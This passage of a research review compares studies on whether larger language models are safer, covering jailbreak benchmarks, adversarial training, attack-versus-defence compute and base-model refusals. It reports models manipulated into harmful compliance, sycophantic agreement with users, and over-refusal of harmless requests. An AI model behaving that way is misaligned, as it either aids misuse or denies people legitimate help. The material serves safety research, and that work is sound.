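A bigger worry is that the paper's main results put the 27-billion-parameter model at 85.5% safe, while a table comparing two judges puts it at 13.5% under the same main judge. Several other models, including GPT-4o, also score much lower in that table, so it may reflect a different set of replies. The table leaves out the three smaller Gemma 3 models, so readers can't check whether the trend holds there. Until someone explains the difference, the order of the four models is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

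Even in this test, the increase with size did not appear in every model family. Five Qwen3.5 models with between 4 and 122 billion parameters gave unsafe replies to between 0.9% and 1.4% of the prompts, with no trend by size. These rates are low, but the models also refused between 16% and 21% of harmless requests. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models became safer with size, with the share of unsafe replies falling from 2.9% at 20 billion parameters to 0.6% at 120 billion.

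### Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters

Llama 3.3 70B did worst of the 24 models in SSP-Bench, giving unsafe replies to 48.3% of the prompts. Deniz and colleagues write that the Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an unsafe rate about 15% lower. Its rate was about 33% if they mean percentage points, or about 41% if they mean a relative reduction. The unsafe rate did not fall further in the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

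This seems to contradict Pal's finding that the 70-billion-parameter Llama was much safer than the small ones. But Pal tested no Llama between 3 and 70 billion parameters. If the 8-billion-parameter model is the safest in the family, Pal would see safety improve steadily with size, while a comparison of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models would show a decline. The two studies also used different versions of the large model, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, and Meta may have changed the safety training in between.

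A straight line would poorly describe a model family with a minimum in the middle of its size range. Studies that compare only two or three sizes can't detect such a minimum, and most families have only a few sizes to compare.

### The Huawei study and worst-case scores

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison. The Huawei researchers sent 4.6 million requests to 32 open-weight models from 13 families, ranging from 3 to 235 billion parameters. They used five existing lists of harmful requests, two of which include many adversarial versions, and manipulated the requests further in several ways. Some of these manipulations need more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window gives.

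The overall comparison averages each model's worst result on each of the five lists, so a model scores low only if it withstands everything that was tried. These results can differ greatly from those for plain requests. One form of manipulation raised the harmful compliance rate of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 0.6% to 96.5%.

Li and colleagues at Huawei found no general correlation between size and safety. Within families, larger Gemma models were safer, while larger gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models were less safe. The researchers therefore conclude that larger models tend to be more vulnerable in most open-weight families.

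That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The gpt-oss and Gemma trends each rest on two models, and any two models show a trend unless they tie. If size had no effect and each of the five families were equally likely to become more or less safe, at least four would become less safe about 19% of the time. The families also aren't independent, since the distilled DeepSeek models started out as Qwen and Llama models.

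Two of their results for Qwen3, a model family whose reasoning users can switch on or off, show how easily the direction can change. The table gives the share of unsafe replies on one of the five lists, without the extra manipulation.

| What the judge checked | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, with reasoning off | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| Answer only, with reasoning on | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Reasoning and answer together | 15.6% | 21.9% |

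The larger model is slightly safer with reasoning off but less safe with it on, and the gap grows if the judge also checks the reasoning. The Huawei researchers count a reply as unsafe when either the reasoning or the answer is unsafe. They admit that their judge sometimes marked reasoning as unsafe when it only discussed a harmful request before refusing it. A larger model that reasons about the danger in more detail could therefore get a worse score without giving the user any more help.

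### Gains and a sudden drop among reasoning models

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful questions. Its overall safety score combines ten measures of the reasoning and the answer. Some of these, such as the length of the reply and of its sentences, are less closely related to harmful compliance than others, such as how dangerous and how usable the answer is. So the table also gives the average danger rating of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

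| Qwen3 model | Overall safety (higher is better) | Danger of answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37.1 | 65.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 54.1 | 28.5 |
| 4 billion | 64.6 | 11.0 |
| 8 billion | 66.6 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion | 71.0 | 5.8 |
| 32 billion | 69.8 | 4.3 |
| 30 billion, mixture of experts | 76.4 | 3.2 |
| 235 billion, mixture of experts | 54.0 | 20.7 |

Scores improve most below 4 billion parameters. Above that, the gains are smaller, and the largest model's overall score drops to about that of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Of the replies from the smaller mixture-of-experts model, 30% lacked an explicit refusal, compared with 80% from the larger one.

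Gao and colleagues think that beyond a certain size, models become too eager to help and start treating malicious requests as if they had a legitimate purpose. The largest Qwen3 model recognised harmful intentions less often than the medium-sized ones. But the evidence for a size threshold comes mainly from this one model, which Alibaba may have trained differently from the others.

The DeepSeek-R1 series doesn't support the theory. Its overall score rises from 33.8 at 1.5 billion parameters to 42.3 at 70 billion, and the full R1, with 671 billion, scores highest at 51.4. Nearly all the improvement among the distilled models comes below 14 billion parameters. The jump to R1 may have little to do with size, because the other models are distilled from it.

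Pal cites Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), who found the reverse for the distilled models. They tested the models with adversarial prompts that a program had optimised to get past refusals, and the harmful compliance rate rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. Gao and colleagues did not manipulate their questions in this way, so both findings may be correct.

### New training at the same size

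If training matters more than size, a developer should be able to make a model much safer without adding parameters. The Huawei results include an example. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B in April 2025 and a retrained reasoning version with the same architecture and parameter count in July. The next table compares the effect of this retraining with the effect of going from 8 to 32 billion parameters within the original Qwen3 release. All the models had reasoning on, and the judge checked both the reasoning and the answer.

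| Comparison | Unsafe, milder manipulation | Unsafe, stronger manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, April to July 2025 | 16.8% to 2.0% | 35.0% to 15.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 to 32 billion parameters | 16.1% to 22.5% | 36.5% to 39.1% |

The July version reduced the unsafe rate by 15 and 20 percentage points, while quadrupling the size raised it by 6 and 3 points. The April version could switch its reasoning on and off, whereas the July version always reasons, and this specialisation may have contributed to the improvement. Either way, the improvement came from training, since the two versions were the same size.

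A newer generation can do better on some safety tests and worse on others. In SSP-Bench, Gemma 4 31B gave unsafe replies to 2.7% of the older tests, compared with 7.8% for Gemma 3 27B. On the new prompts, Gemma 4 did worse, at 20.0% compared with 14.5%. The second comparison is less reliable because the two generations probably didn't answer quite the same questions. The published percentages for cybercrime are consistent with 118 prompts for the Gemma 3 models and 151 for all the others. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between the four Gemma 3 models.

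Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, also concluded that design choices seem to matter more than parameter count within the families they tested. Two of their three tasks tested whether models stick to the facts in a text, so only part of their evidence concerns whether models help with harmful requests. They called for controlled experiments to confirm the pattern.

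### Small and large versions of closed models

Companies with closed models often sell a cheap, fast version alongside a more capable one. The cheaper version is probably smaller, but the two may also differ in training, reasoning time and filters, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the effect of size.

Pal tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro. On plain requests, the harmful compliance rates were 2.0% for Flash and 1.8% for Pro, a difference of about one reply in 400. On adversarial prompts, they were 13.4% and 9.4%. Pro looks a little safer, but the four-point gap could be due to chance.

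For the next generation, Gemini 3, the Huawei researchers report rates of 0.8% for Flash and 1.5% for Pro on one list of plain requests, a difference of about four replies out of 520. With manipulated requests, the rates rose to 84% for Flash and 76% for Pro. Their text attributes the Flash figures to Pro, so one version must be wrong. The discrepancy matters little for plain requests, because both models almost always refused them.

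SSP-Bench tested only the cheaper models of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 generations, so it doesn't compare them with the more expensive ones. Its short names are misleading, because the model it lists as GPT-5 is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, and "Gemini 3" is the Flash version.

### Why studies of the same models disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when the comparison covers only models that more than one study tested. Deniz and colleagues report that Gemma 3 models become less safe as they get larger, while the Huawei researchers report that they become safer. But the Huawei comparison apparently covers only the models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Deniz and colleagues also found the larger of those two slightly safer. The decline they report comes from the smaller models.

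Other disagreements are real, as the table shows.

| Models | Larger one safer | Smaller one safer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 and 27 billion | Deniz and colleagues (slightly); Li and colleagues at Huawei | |
| gpt-oss, 20 and 120 billion | Deniz and colleagues | Li and colleagues at Huawei |
| Qwen3, 8 and 32 billion, reasoning on | Gao and colleagues | Li and colleagues at Huawei |
| Llama, 8 and 70 billion | | Deniz and colleagues; Li and colleagues at Huawei |
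| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models | Gao and colleagues | Li and colleagues at Huawei; Wu and colleagues |

The studies' results probably differ in large part because they tested different ranges of sizes. Pal found the steepest drop between models below 8 billion parameters and those above 70 billion, and Gao and colleagues found the largest gains below 4 billion. HarmBench tested no models below 7 billion and found no effect of size. A very small model may struggle to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and once a model can do this reliably, extra parameters may add little. Gemma 3 doesn't fit this explanation, because its smallest model was the safest.

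The choice of prompts also matters. In each of the three disagreements in the table, the Huawei researchers found the smaller model safer. Their overall scores reflect the worst result from several kinds of manipulation. Wang and colleagues had already found that some adversarial prompts work better on larger models, apparently because the prompts only work if the model understands them. Pal used prompts that earlier researchers had published. Developers may have trained their large models to resist these, but a prompt that a program has optimised against a particular model is new to that model.

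Reasoning could account for only part of the conflict over Qwen3. Gao and colleagues found that reasoning made the medium-sized Qwen3 models safer, while the Huawei researchers found that it made the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters less safe, even when they looked only at the final answers. The two groups used different questions and judges, and someone would have to swap these one at a time to find out which changes the result.

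## Experiments that train several sizes in the same way

Comparisons of released model families gave mixed results, partly because a developer can train each size differently. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking models of several sizes that learned from the same text and giving them all the same further training and the same test. If the larger models then do better, a difference in training can't be the reason.

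The design still has weaknesses. A training recipe can suit one size better than another, for instance if the researchers collected their training data with the largest model. Training is also partly random, so two runs at the same size can give different results. Because training is expensive, most of these experiments cover models that are old or small by today's standards.

### Anthropic's models from 2021 and 2022

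Anthropic's early experiments used seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. Askell and colleagues first tried prompting, which leaves the models unchanged, using the 14 polite conversations they had invented.

Prompting seemed to work best on the large models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that the prompt reduced large models' capability only slightly and that, with the prompt in place, larger models were more accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the prompt had reduced toxic output in the earlier tests, especially at 52 billion parameters. Those tests used a fixed list of test inputs, though, and nobody was trying to get around the prompt.

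Askell and colleagues also added an extra stage of pretraining for preference models, before any training on human choices. Bai and colleagues reused this method at all seven sizes. The preference models' accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of their size, so each fourfold increase in parameters brought a similar gain.

To measure how well preference models of different sizes handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, Bai and colleagues trained them to minimise a total error of the form

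L = L(helpfulness) + λ · L(harmlessness)

where a higher λ puts more weight on harmlessness. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in the smallest model and by only 1.5% in the largest. Bai and colleagues suggest that the large models were better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, so they could become stricter about the harmful ones without misjudging the rest.

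A side experiment in the same paper compares the value of model size with that of training data. Bai and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests by measuring how much a model's internal activity differed from its activity on ordinary requests. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a random harmful request as more unusual than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

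| Model | Harmful examples provided | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 52 billion parameters | none | about 0.85 |
| 13 million parameters | 10 | 0.86 |
| 52 billion parameters | 10 | 0.94 |

With ten examples, the smallest model matched a model 4,000 times its size that had none. The large model was still better when both had the examples. This experiment measured detection, and a model that can recognise a harmful request won't necessarily refuse it.

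### What the training cost small models

Bai and colleagues then trained assistants at all seven sizes with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using the preference models' scores as the reward. They wanted to know whether teaching a model to be helpful and harmless would make it worse at other things, a loss known as an "alignment tax".

The effect of RLHF on average accuracy across seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and story completion depended on model size. When the questions came with no worked examples, RLHF lowered the scores of the small models and raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. When worked examples came first, the two large models scored about the same as before RLHF. After RLHF, small models that had specialised in Python also wrote fewer correct programs, while large ones wrote more.

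A developer with a small model may therefore have to give up some capability to make it harmless. This could be one reason some small released models have had little safety training, although Bai and colleagues didn't study that.

The exact size at which the tax disappears is less certain. Nearly all the human choices used to train the preference models came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. Small models write differently, so the preference models were scoring text unlike anything they had learned from. Although the recipe was the same at every size, the data suited the largest model best, which Bai and colleagues mention as a possible explanation for the losses. Training at small sizes was also often unstable.

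The format of some tests may also have exaggerated the contrast between large and small models. Bai and colleagues listed the possible answers in the multiple-choice questions, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones. For programming, they found that a good prompt improved the large model slightly more than RLHF did, so RLHF probably taught it little new about code.

### 324 people try to provoke bad behaviour

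Ganguli and colleagues used three of the sizes to test harmlessness directly. They recruited 324 people in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to make an AI assistant "behave badly". Participants chose their own topics and usually wrote one to four messages. After each message, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their success from 0 to 4. The researchers assigned the models at random and didn't tell participants which one they were talking to.

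The experiment produced 38,961 conversations with models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions. A preference model scored every reply for harmlessness, and the researchers compared the models by the lowest score in each conversation.

| Version | What the researchers did | Harmlessness score with size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Showed the model one example conversation | Flat |
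| Prompted | Used the 14 polite conversations | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | Generated 16 replies and kept the two with the best scores | Flat, but high at every size |
| RLHF | Trained the model to earn good scores | Rose with size |

Size made little difference in the plain models, which had no safety training. The prompt also made little difference at any size, which conflicts with the earlier results on toxic output. At 52 billion parameters, the prompted model scored slightly worse than the plain one. Ganguli and colleagues think the earlier tests were easier because their prompts were less hostile than those written by a person looking for weaknesses.

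Among the models trained with RLHF, the larger ones were harder to provoke into giving harmful responses. Extra parameters therefore seemed to help when a model was trained to be harmless, but had no noticeable effect otherwise.

Rejection sampling, however, worked about equally well at all three sizes, although it also relied on a preference model that had learned about harm. Even at 52 billion parameters, the RLHF model only matched it. A small model can thus be about as harmless as a large one with RLHF if the preference model picks the best of 16 replies, but this requires generating 16 replies each time. The researchers also had the impression that the rejection-sampling models were harmless largely because they were evasive. Size was therefore an advantage only when the model itself had to learn from the preference scores, rather than having a separate model choose among its replies.

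### How solid the RLHF trend is

In the participants' own ratings, however, Ganguli and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and success for any of the four versions.

Either measure could be misleading, because people disagreed a lot about what counted as success. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original participant was 0.32, where 1 is complete agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure. Ratings this noisy could easily hide a moderate trend.

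The harmlessness score is more consistent, but it comes from the same kind of preference model that rewarded the RLHF models during training. A larger model's higher score may therefore overstate how much better it is at avoiding harm. The advantage of rejection sampling is more convincing because it appeared in both measures.

Ganguli and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. About 50 people carried out roughly 80% of the attempts, and some were much better at it than others. The RLHF trend remained after the researchers adjusted for who was attacking, how harmful their stated aim was and which website had recruited them. However, the trend is based on three model sizes, and the preference models were trained on data from conversations with the largest model, as in the capability tests. It is plausible that the effect of size depends on the training, but this experiment alone doesn't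 establish it.

### FAR.AI's study of adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested the same idea with many more sizes. It used the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and suit this kind of experiment because every size was trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens. It also used Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

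Most of their tests were classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a task and then added a short piece of text, chosen by a program to make the model give the wrong answer. They counted only examples that the model had classified correctly without the added text, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes wouldn't distort the result.

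Classifying spam is very different from refusing to help a criminal. But classification tasks have correct answers, so no judge is needed to score the results, and even the smallest models can do them. Companies also use classifiers as content filters, so their resistance to this sort of manipulation matters in its own right.

Without any defence, larger models were sometimes harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed.

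Chance explains some of this. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) reported in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a post about the early results, that the random starting point of training, or starting from a slightly earlier version of the same pretrained model, could matter more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Researchers who train each size only once could mistake this variation for an effect of size.

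### More efficient with examples, less efficient with computation

The researchers then defended the models with adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the manipulated examples, with their correct labels, to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some manipulated and some ordinary. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%.

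Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they needed more computation overall. A large model is still the better choice when adversarial examples are scarce, for instance because people have to write them by hand. A small model takes less computation to protect, which matters more when examples are easy to produce and computing time is expensive.

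An early summary, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, said that larger models respond "substantially better" to adversarial training. The latest version of the study, from 2025, is more cautious in several ways:

- In the early experiments, small models seemed to level off at a lower standard of robustness. With more rounds, models of all sizes got the attack's success rate below 5%.
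- Large models that started with an advantage kept it, but training didn't increase it.
- The early post reported that training against a weak attack protected only the larger models from a stronger one. In the later experiments, this kind of training helped the small models more.

The large models adapted better when the researchers moved the added text, which came at the end of every training example. When it appeared a little before the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

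In one experiment with harmful requests, Howe and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already trained as assistants. The larger models were consistently harder to manipulate. They also refused more before any manipulation. The smallest model refused about 56% of the requests, and the one with 14 billion parameters refused 98%. Pal found that the smallest model complied with only 12% of plain requests, so the rates depend on the requests and the judge. Howe and colleagues attribute the trend to safety training, from which larger models learn more efficiently. That fits their other results, but Alibaba trained these models and may not have trained every size in the same way.

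### Attackers against defenders

Attackers can also spend more on computation, so it isn't enough to know that a defence improves with effort. Howe and colleagues therefore calculated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the results for each Pythia model lay near a straight line, which corresponds to

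attack computation ∝ (defence computation)^s

where s is the slope of the line. If s is 1, the attacker has to double spending whenever the defender does. At every size the slope was below 1, so attackers could keep up by spending proportionally less.

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.8. If the defender doubles its spending, the attacker has to spend 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as much as before. After ten doublings, the defender is spending 1,024 times its original amount, while the attacker needs to spend only 256 times its original amount. The slope was even less favourable to the defender for kinds of attack the model hadn't trained against.

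When the model was larger, the attacker needed more compute to overcome any given amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. But their suggestion extends a trend in spam classifiers of up to 12 billion parameters to much larger models, and it assumes that attackers don't find better methods. Their finding that attackers had the advantage at every size tested is much better supported.

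### The alignment burden

Canale's preprint turns the question around. It asks how much work it takes to make models of different sizes equally safe, and calls this work the alignment burden. To measure it, a researcher has to fix several things in advance: the risk, the test, the acceptable failure rate, the training method, and whether to count the work in training examples or computation. The burden is then the amount needed to bring a model from its starting point to the target. Canale describes how it changes with size as

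B(N) = a · N^α

Here N is the model's size, a is a constant and α is the exponent estimated from the experiment. If a developer's budget grows in proportion to the model, the share spent on the correction is proportional to B(N)/N = a · N^(α−1). As the model grows, this share shrinks if α is below 1, stays the same if α is 1, and rises if α is above 1. With an exponent of 0.5, larger models still need more work in total, but the work grows more slowly than the model.

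Canale first applied the formula to data published by Howe and colleagues. For eight Pythia sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters, Canale measured the computation needed to bring the attack's success rate on spam down to 10%. This computation grew with model size with an exponent of 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.78). The exponent for the number of training examples was −0.42, so larger models needed fewer examples but more computation, as Howe and colleagues had found. The correction took about 0.3% of the computation used for pretraining in the smallest model and about 0.03% in the largest.

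The training recipe was not quite the same at every size. To keep compute similar, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and they strengthened the training attacks more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the compute figures for small models and made the exponent look too low. The four smallest sizes shared a recipe, but the exponent estimated from them, 0.25, is too uncertain to show whether Canale is right.

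### Correcting Qwen2.5 at seven sizes

For a second study, Canale used one method to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Before this, the models had only been pretrained. Training adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. It stopped once a model had met the target at two checks in a row, provided that its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hadn't changed by more than two percentage points.

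Each question offered two answers. The truthfulness test measured how often a model chose a common falsehood, with a target of at most 10%. The test of stated dispositions covered topics such as seeking power, acquiring wealth and accepting correction, with a target of at most 5% risky answers. A third test measured sycophancy, here meaning agreement with whatever view the user had expressed.

The largest model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest (72 / 0.5). With an exponent of 0.48, correcting the largest model takes about 11 times as much computation (144^0.48). The last column gives the same calculation for each result.

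| What the training corrected | Exponent | 95% interval | Growth in effort when size grows 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 | 0.8 times |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 11 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 | 62 times |
| For comparison: effort in proportion to size | 1 | | 144 times |

The interval for dispositions corresponds to a 6- to 20-fold increase, still far less than 144-fold. Canale leaves sycophancy undecided because the interval for its exponent includes 1. The planned analysis gave sycophancy an exponent of 0.89, but the single run at 72 billion parameters behaved oddly, so Canale added two more.

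A bad tendency can grow with model size and still take fairly few examples to correct. Before this training, the smallest model agreed with the user's view 61% of the time and the largest 96%, yet the largest usually needed only 128 to 256 examples to reach the target. Testing the models only before this training would have shown that the tendency was worse in large models, but not how easily training could change it.

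The smallest model met the target in only one of its six truthfulness and disposition runs, because it lost too much general knowledge while learning the correction. Bai and colleagues had seen small models lose capability in a similar way, using a different method and different models.

### Why the exponents may not hold for larger models

The truthfulness result partly reflects how much the models' error rates differed before any training. The smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%, already close to the 10% target. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57. The result for dispositions barely changed under a similar check, since all the models started with roughly the same share of risky answers.

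The exponents also rose towards the top of the size range. Canale estimates that the local exponent at 72 billion parameters was about 1.15 for truthfulness and 0.99 for dispositions, both with wide margins of error. Most of the apparent advantage came from the smaller sizes, and at the largest sizes the effort may have been growing as fast as the model.

This would follow mathematically if a risk had several parts that grow at different rates. In an invented example, the burden is 9·N^0.5 + N^1.5, where N is 1 for the smallest model. At that size, the slower-growing part makes up 90% of the total, and the overall exponent is 0.6. At nine times that size, the two parts are equal and the exponent is 1. At 100 times, it is about 1.4. A researcher who tested only the small models would conclude that size helps, which would be wrong for the large ones. Canale proves that the overall exponent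 rises with size for any sum of such terms, although real burdens need not have this form.

Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition tests on five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Both exponents were again below 1, at −0.53 and 0.30. But the 0.30 figure depended heavily on the smallest model; without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval that included 1.

This is a preprint by one author, and its tests are narrow. A model choosing between two printed answers may learn something about the format that doesn't carry over to ordinary conversation. The calculation also omits the effort of finding the faults, which for a real assistant could be greater than the effort of correcting them. Most importantly for harmlessness, none of the Qwen tests measured whether a model refuses a harmful request. Canale explored a test with adversarial prompts during development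 but dropped it before registering the study, so there is still no exponent for the effort of teaching an assistant to refuse.

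## Released models compared with the models they came from

Most people who use a model can't rerun its training to find out what it changed, but they can compare the released model with the model it came from. These comparisons cover models in real use, including some that would cost too much to train for an experiment, though they show only the combined effect of everything the maker did.

A fine-tuned model may give harmful help more often than its parent for different reasons:

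- The maker removed refusals on purpose, either by filtering them out of the training data or by altering a safety-trained model so that it stops refusing.
- The maker left safety out of the data, so a pretrained model learned to follow instructions but never saw examples of declining harmful ones.
- The model lost its safety by accident, because the maker took a safety-trained parent and trained it for another purpose, such as mathematical reasoning.

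All of these cases could produce the same harmful compliance rate. A maker who weakened refusals by accident will probably want to repair them, while one who removed them on purpose got the intended result. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what safety training the parent model had and what the new training data contained.

### Why the parent is hard to test

A pretrained model's reply depends heavily on the text around the request, so researchers have to choose a format before they can test one.

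Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* that Google's pretrained Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when they used the format Google uses for the chat version. They got usable replies after changing the label for the second speaker from "model" to "assistant" and adding colons. The pretrained Qwen 1.5 model gave usable replies in its official chat format.

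A comment under their post gives a more extreme example, from the pretrained Pythia 12B. When the prompt contained only labels for a user and an assistant, the model refused 13% of harmful requests. When an introduction describing a helpful and polite AI assistant was added, it refused all of them. Some of these refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which a model claims it doesn't understand the request or can't do the task. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so either figure could be used as the parent's refusal rate.

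Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, placed five example exchanges, two of them about safety, before each request to the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The models complied with no more than 6% of the harmful requests on two public lists, a lower rate than that of many official assistants.

But the models also refused many harmless questions that contained alarming words, and how many they refused depended on what the two safety examples said. The models answered 48% to 65% of the harmless questions when the examples included a stock refusal such as "I can't help with that", and 68% to 84% when the examples only explained the danger. A researcher could therefore change how safe or how overcautious the same parent model looks by editing a few lines of text.

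### Refusals before any safety training

In their main experiment, Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test, to three pretrained models and a chat model made from each. Two of the chat models were the official ones for Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). The third was Vicuna 7B, which was built on Meta's LLaMA 1 7B.

| | Pretrained models | Chat models |
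|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests | 48% | 90% |
| Refused harmless requests | 3% | 3% |

These are averages over the three models. The pretrained models refused harmful requests about half as often as the chat models did, but like the chat models, they rarely refused harmless ones. Kissane and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a common phrase such as "I'm sorry". They expected this to miss some refusals, and they read replies as a check. They warn against relying on the exact rates because small edits to the prompt can change them.

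A pretrained model may already have some tendency to refuse, so a model fine-tuned from it without safety data could still refuse sometimes.

Readers of the post disagreed about where the refusals came from. Some doubted that the recent models were purely pretrained in the usual sense. ChatGPT's conversations may have spread across the web and into the training text, or the developers may have put similar material there themselves. Commenters pointed out that the technical report on Qwen2, the next generation of Qwen, describes pretraining data that included text generated by Qwen 1.5 and examples of instructions. Google had also filtered Gemma 2's data to remove unsafe text. Kissane and colleagues accepted the point and added it to their list of limitations.

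These explanations don't fit LLaMA 1 well. Meta collected its web text before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, yet the model refused about half of the harmful requests. One commenter had argued that filtering probably explained the refusals in newer models, but withdrew the comment after considering LLaMA 1. Others offered a simpler explanation, which is that assistants in ordinary writing often decline criminal requests, so a model predicting an assistant's reply would do the same. One of them added that a model would probably predict a less scrupulous reply from a "henchman" than from an assistant.

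Both explanations may be partly right. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while the newer pretrained models often refused in the style of a chatbot. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, refusals depended on the same pattern of internal activity in the pretrained and chat versions, and strengthening this pattern made the pretrained models refuse more. Later training seems to have reinforced a tendency these two models already had. The patterns matched less well in LLaMA 1, but it was a weaker model that sometimes repeated the request instead of answering, so the absence of ChatGPT text may not explain the difference.

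The distinction has become harder to draw since then, now that some developers deliberately put instructions into pretraining, as with Olmo 3.

### What official instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning can make a model more harmful when users ask for harmful output. Ouyang and colleagues reported an early example in 2022 with InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. When both models were prompted to be toxic, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's. GPT-3 had not been trained to refuse such requests, so InstructGPT was probably more toxic because it followed instructions better.

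That result is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since put much more work into refusals. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 more recent pretrained models with their official instruction-tuned versions. Its test, M-ALERT, contains about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages: English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The table gives the share labelled unsafe, averaged over languages and topics.

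| Model | Pretrained | Official instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 31.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 31.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 28.7% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 29.2% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 30.5% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 36.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 39.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 39.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 32.4% | 2.2% |
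| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 24.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 12.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 12.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 21.5% | 1.7% |

The official version was safer in every pair, usually by a wide margin. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the developers' dedicated safety tuning. The comparison can't separate the effect of that tuning from the rest of the training, but InstructGPT gives reason to doubt that learning to follow instructions alone would have been enough.

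The figures for the pretrained models are easy to misread because garbled or off-topic replies normally count as safe. The prompt format also matters. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 30.5% of these prompts, but when given Kim and Kim's five examples, it complied with at most 6% of the requests on each of their lists. The two tests used different requests and judges, but the examples probably account for much of the gap.

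Size made more difference before instruction tuning than after it. Among the pretrained Qwen models, the unsafe rate fell from 39% at the smallest size to 12% at 32 billion parameters, then rose again at 72 billion. Most of the tuned Qwen models had unsafe rates between 1% and 3%, and only the two smallest were clearly worse. The three pretrained Gemma models hardly differed, so size alone doesn't explain the Qwen trend. Alibaba's choice of pretraining data may also have contributed.

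Friedrich and colleagues recommend that people who plan to fine-tune a pretrained model on their own instructions start with a safer one, especially if they have no good safety data. They didn't test this advice by fine-tuning any of the models, though it sounds sensible. The InstructGPT results are again a reason for caution, because a pretrained model that rarely produces harmful text may do so more often once it has learned to follow instructions.

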